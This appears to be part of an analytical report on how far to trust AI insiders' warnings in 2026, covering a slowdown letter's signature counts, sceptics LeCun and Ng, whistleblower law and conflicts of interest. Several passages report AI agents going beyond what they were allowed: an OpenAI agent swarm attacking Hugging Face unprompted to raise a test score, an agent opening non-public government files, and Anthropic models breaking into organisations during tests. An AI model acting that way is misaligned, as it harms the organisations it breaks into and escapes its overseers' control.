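Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), the head of the company he had left, also called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet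 and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei does not want AI development to stop. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. In November 2026, he still called a pause neither feasible nor desirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

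### How many people could have signed

A count of signatures is hard to interpret without the number of people who could have signed. Nobody can work that out for the extinction statement of 2023, because it was open to scientists and public figures worldwide. Rough figures exist for employees of particular companies. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, counted the names under "Pacing the Frontier" on its first evening and took the size of each company's staff from LinkedIn. The table adds two earlier letters for comparison.

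| Letter and group | Signed | Could have signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", current OpenAI staff, 2024 | 4 | At least 770 | 0.5% or less |
| "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Letter for Sam Altman's return, OpenAI, 2023 | About 700 | About 770 | About 90% |

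The Google figure is the least reliable. Some signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the staff of Google's parent company at nearly 200,000. If all of them could have signed, the share who did is 0.1%. The headcounts also include recruiters and sales staff, though some of them signed too.

The last row, for comparison, is a letter that about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed in November 2023, demanding Altman's return after the board dismissed him as chief executive. Their jobs and shares were at stake, and colleagues were urging each other to sign. Far fewer signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the 3.3% figure is best read as a minimum for the share of OpenAI's staff who supported its request. Some of the others would not have heard of it by the first evening, some may have feared the publicity,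 and some may have thought it too weak.

The warnings also come from overlapping groups of people. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed both "Right to Warn" and "Pacing the Frontier", and Ziegler had by then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list of signatories, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei. An outsider who had already taken the July letter into account should not have counted these three as new critics in September.

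### Why LeCun and Ng are not alarmed

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. They learn to predict text, and in his view they lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that even animals have. In May 2024, after the co-leader of a safety team resigned from OpenAI, LeCun wrote that before worrying about how to control machines smarter than people, we should have the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He compared the worry to worrying in 1925 about how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers made such aircraft safe through decades of gradual improvement, and he expects the same with AI.

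LeCun also denies that an intelligent machine would want power. He argues that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, while orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, show little interest in dominance. In his view, a machine would have the goals that engineers gave it, and engineers could build limits into its design.

The usual reply to LeCun's argument about motives is instrumental convergence, by which a machine with no wish to dominate might still break rules that stand between it and its goal. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's model was trying to score higher on an internal test, according to The Next Web. The attack weakens LeCun's argument and also shows that a system can do harm without being intelligent in the way he means. But he could answer that it exposed a fault in language models, which he already considers a bad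 design, and that the harm was limited and OpenAI could correct the fault.

In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he asked worried researchers, including Hinton, how they thought AI could kill everyone. He found their arguments vague and thought many amounted to saying that it could happen. He also gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, access to a pretend command that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and added that people were the main cause of them. He repeated the test with different wordings, and GPT-4 never used the command.

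Ng is also calm about AI because he thinks people already control companies and governments far more powerful than any individual, imperfectly but well enough to benefit from them. He also argues that AI could help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics, so slowing it down might make extinction more likely. He wants governments to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, as they do with electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

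We can learn little from the experiment about systems built since, because it tested one model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. By 2026, OpenAI's agents were attacking a real company without being told to. Ng's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Most core melts at nuclear plants happened in ways that Rasmussen's team had not described, so a danger can be real before anyone can say how it will happen. But people could defend any baseless fear with the same argument.

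Insiders who are not alarmed have had no statement like "Pacing the Frontier" to sign, so nobody knows how many there are. Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", but Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, complained on the day of its release that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### What critics have risked

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the company asked him to promise never to criticize it, and if he refused, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused. The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning it, so the public could not know why OpenAI's former staff were so quiet.

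The news outlet Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. OpenAI promised not to take back earned shares and released most former employees from their agreement not to criticize it. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but his sincerity has to be judged by what he expected to lose when he refused, which was most of his family's wealth. The release also made those employees' silence somewhat better evidence that they weren't worried, though agreements to keep company secrets remained.

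People who stay at a company can still fear for their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger legal protection, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissal may deter other employees from speaking up either way.

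Insiders seem to risk less by voicing criticism at Anthropic. Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and earlier protests by departing researchers had mostly been aimed at OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Coxon himself gave up his pay and unvested shares. He had been at the company for four months, and shares start to vest after six.

Signing "Pacing the Frontier" probably carried little risk for most people. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Amodei signed it. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her boss, and may have felt more pressure to join in than to stay out. The 533 Anthropic names on the first day's list are therefore weak evidence that people were willing to take risks to speak out, although someone who signed before the endorsement took a slightly bigger risk. The 62 signatories from Meta deserve more weight, because their chief executive was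 publicly attacking that kind of talk. Almost a quarter of signatories (267 of 1,134) stayed anonymous, so some evidently still expected repercussions, or at least disliked the attention.

### What the law protects

American law gives little protection to someone in Coxon's position. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, and the laws for private firms mostly protect people who report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Building a dangerous AI model may not break any law. Most state laws have the same gap, though New York's does not. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects employees who report a danger only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers only staff whose job is to deal with such risks, and only when they report to managers or officials. A pretraining researcher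 who posted a warning online would probably meet neither of these last two conditions.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed up the original bill in late September by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

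The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would give them six years to bring a claim. It offers no reward, so people would have little financial reason to invent dangers. The word "specific" could exclude many of the best-known warnings. Coxon named no faulty system or skipped test, so even this bill might not protect him. An engineer who reported that a particular model could escape from its test environment would have a better claim. If Congress passes the bill, it would mostly encourage narrow reports that investigators can check, which is also the kind of claim that insiders got right at NASA and GE.

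### Who gains from a warning

Sceptics have two theories about how a company could profit from calling its own product dangerous. One is that the warning advertises the product's power. The other, which Ng put forward in October 2023, is that some large companies spread fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Lobbyists could then use that fear to argue for laws that would cripple open-source AI.

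Of the insiders who criticize AI, company heads have the most to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value, while noting that some readers called Amodei's essay a marketing ploy. Karpf is mainly concerned with who should set the pace, and his case against letting the industry police itself doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

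Amodei's main example of danger was also a rival's failure, although he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He acknowledges that a reputation for safety is useful, writing in his November essay that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. This admission is more credible than his claim in the same essay that the company has often given up revenue for its mission, because the admission helps his critics.

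Other facts fit the marketing theory poorly. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, about five years before he had a company to promote. He also committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access before any competitor had agreed to, although this exposes Anthropic to embarrassment. Altman gave up less when he matched the promise, because his main rival had already made it.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the companies behind "Pacing the Frontier" that "they could just stop". But continuing to build while calling for a joint slowdown is little evidence of what a company's leaders believe, sincere or not. Suppose a chief executive thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if everyone races, 21% if her own fairly careful company drops out, and 10% if everyone slows down together. She would keep building and call for a joint slowdown. A chief executive who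 cared only about revenue could do the same, knowing that a joint slowdown might never come.

A California bill, SB 1047, provided a partial test of Ng's theory in 2024. It would have imposed safety duties mainly on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave guarded support after amendments. Ng also opposed it, because he thought it would hurt open-source developers. The governor vetoed it. If OpenAI's leaders had warned of extinction mainly to bring about regulation, they passed up a good opportunity to get it. But they may have wanted a different law that suited them better, so the episode counts only against the simplest version of the theory.

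Employees with shares have some of the same interests as their bosses but much less influence over the rules. A shared slowdown might protect the value of a leading company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or reduce it by delaying new products, so it's unclear whether their employees would gain from one. Meta was behind, and a slowdown could make it harder to catch up, so the marketing theory explains the Meta signatures least well.

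Departed staff usually gain little from making their former employer look powerful. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation and that he was leaving the industry. But critics who leave may gain attention and a new career. Kokotajlo now leads a forecasting group that would attract less support if people stopped worrying about AI. His refusal to sign in 2024 is no less convincing for that, because he could not have counted on that career when he put $2 million at risk.

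The charge is weaker still for academics. Hinton has retired and Bengio runs a non-profit that works on safer AI, so neither needs the public to think OpenAI's products are powerful, though Bengio's organisation depends on donors who take the danger seriously. Experts who are less worried have interests too. While LeCun worked for Meta, the company was giving its models away, and strict rules on open models would have hurt it. He has since founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models. Ng invests in AI start-ups. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of the share sale should also discount LeCun's and Ng's reassurances.

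In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, used the term "criti-hype" for a problem that can arise even when nobody profits from it. Critics take a company's sales claims at face value and turn them into warnings, repeating the company's mistake about what its technology can do. An outsider can test for this by checking whether anyone without a stake in the company's success has confirmed the claimed abilities. In 2021 there was often no such confirmation. In 2026 Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, was the first to publicly report the attack on its systems. Its report supports the claim that AI agents can break into other companies' computers, but not the claim that they will soon be able to kill everyone.

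### What insiders knew, and when

Hilton and colleagues argued for protecting critics because insiders have private knowledge. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the public learned of it in September. For some weeks, people inside the company knew an important fact about its systems that survey respondents elsewhere could not have taken into account.

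From June until August, however, OpenAI did not know about the incident either, so an employee who warned about AI agents in July could not have been relying on it, no matter how good her access was. An insider has access to one company at most, and Coxon was working for Anthropic by then, so he would not normally have heard about the incident before everyone else.

The attack on Hugging Face is an even clearer case. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. At other times the company knows first. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. Outsiders learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic announced them.

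These delays are a good reason to listen when insiders describe what has already happened, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. When an agent opens files it should not see and nobody notices for weeks, the company's controls have failed. To infer a risk of human extinction from that failure, one must also assume that later systems will be far more capable, that controls won't improve enough, and that people won't be able to stop the harm once it begins. The Australian incident should therefore raise a listener's estimate of the risk of extinction only slightly, and by even less if they have already accounted for the attack on Hugging Face, which revealed much the same weakness.

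Embedded evaluators could reduce the public's dependence on resignations and leaks. Anthropic has begun working with some, according to Amodei's November essay. If their contracts let them publish what they find, the public could learn of incidents sooner after a company discovers them. But before August, OpenAI itself did not know for weeks what its agent had done. Evaluators could do less to shorten that kind of delay, because doing so requires better monitoring of the agents.
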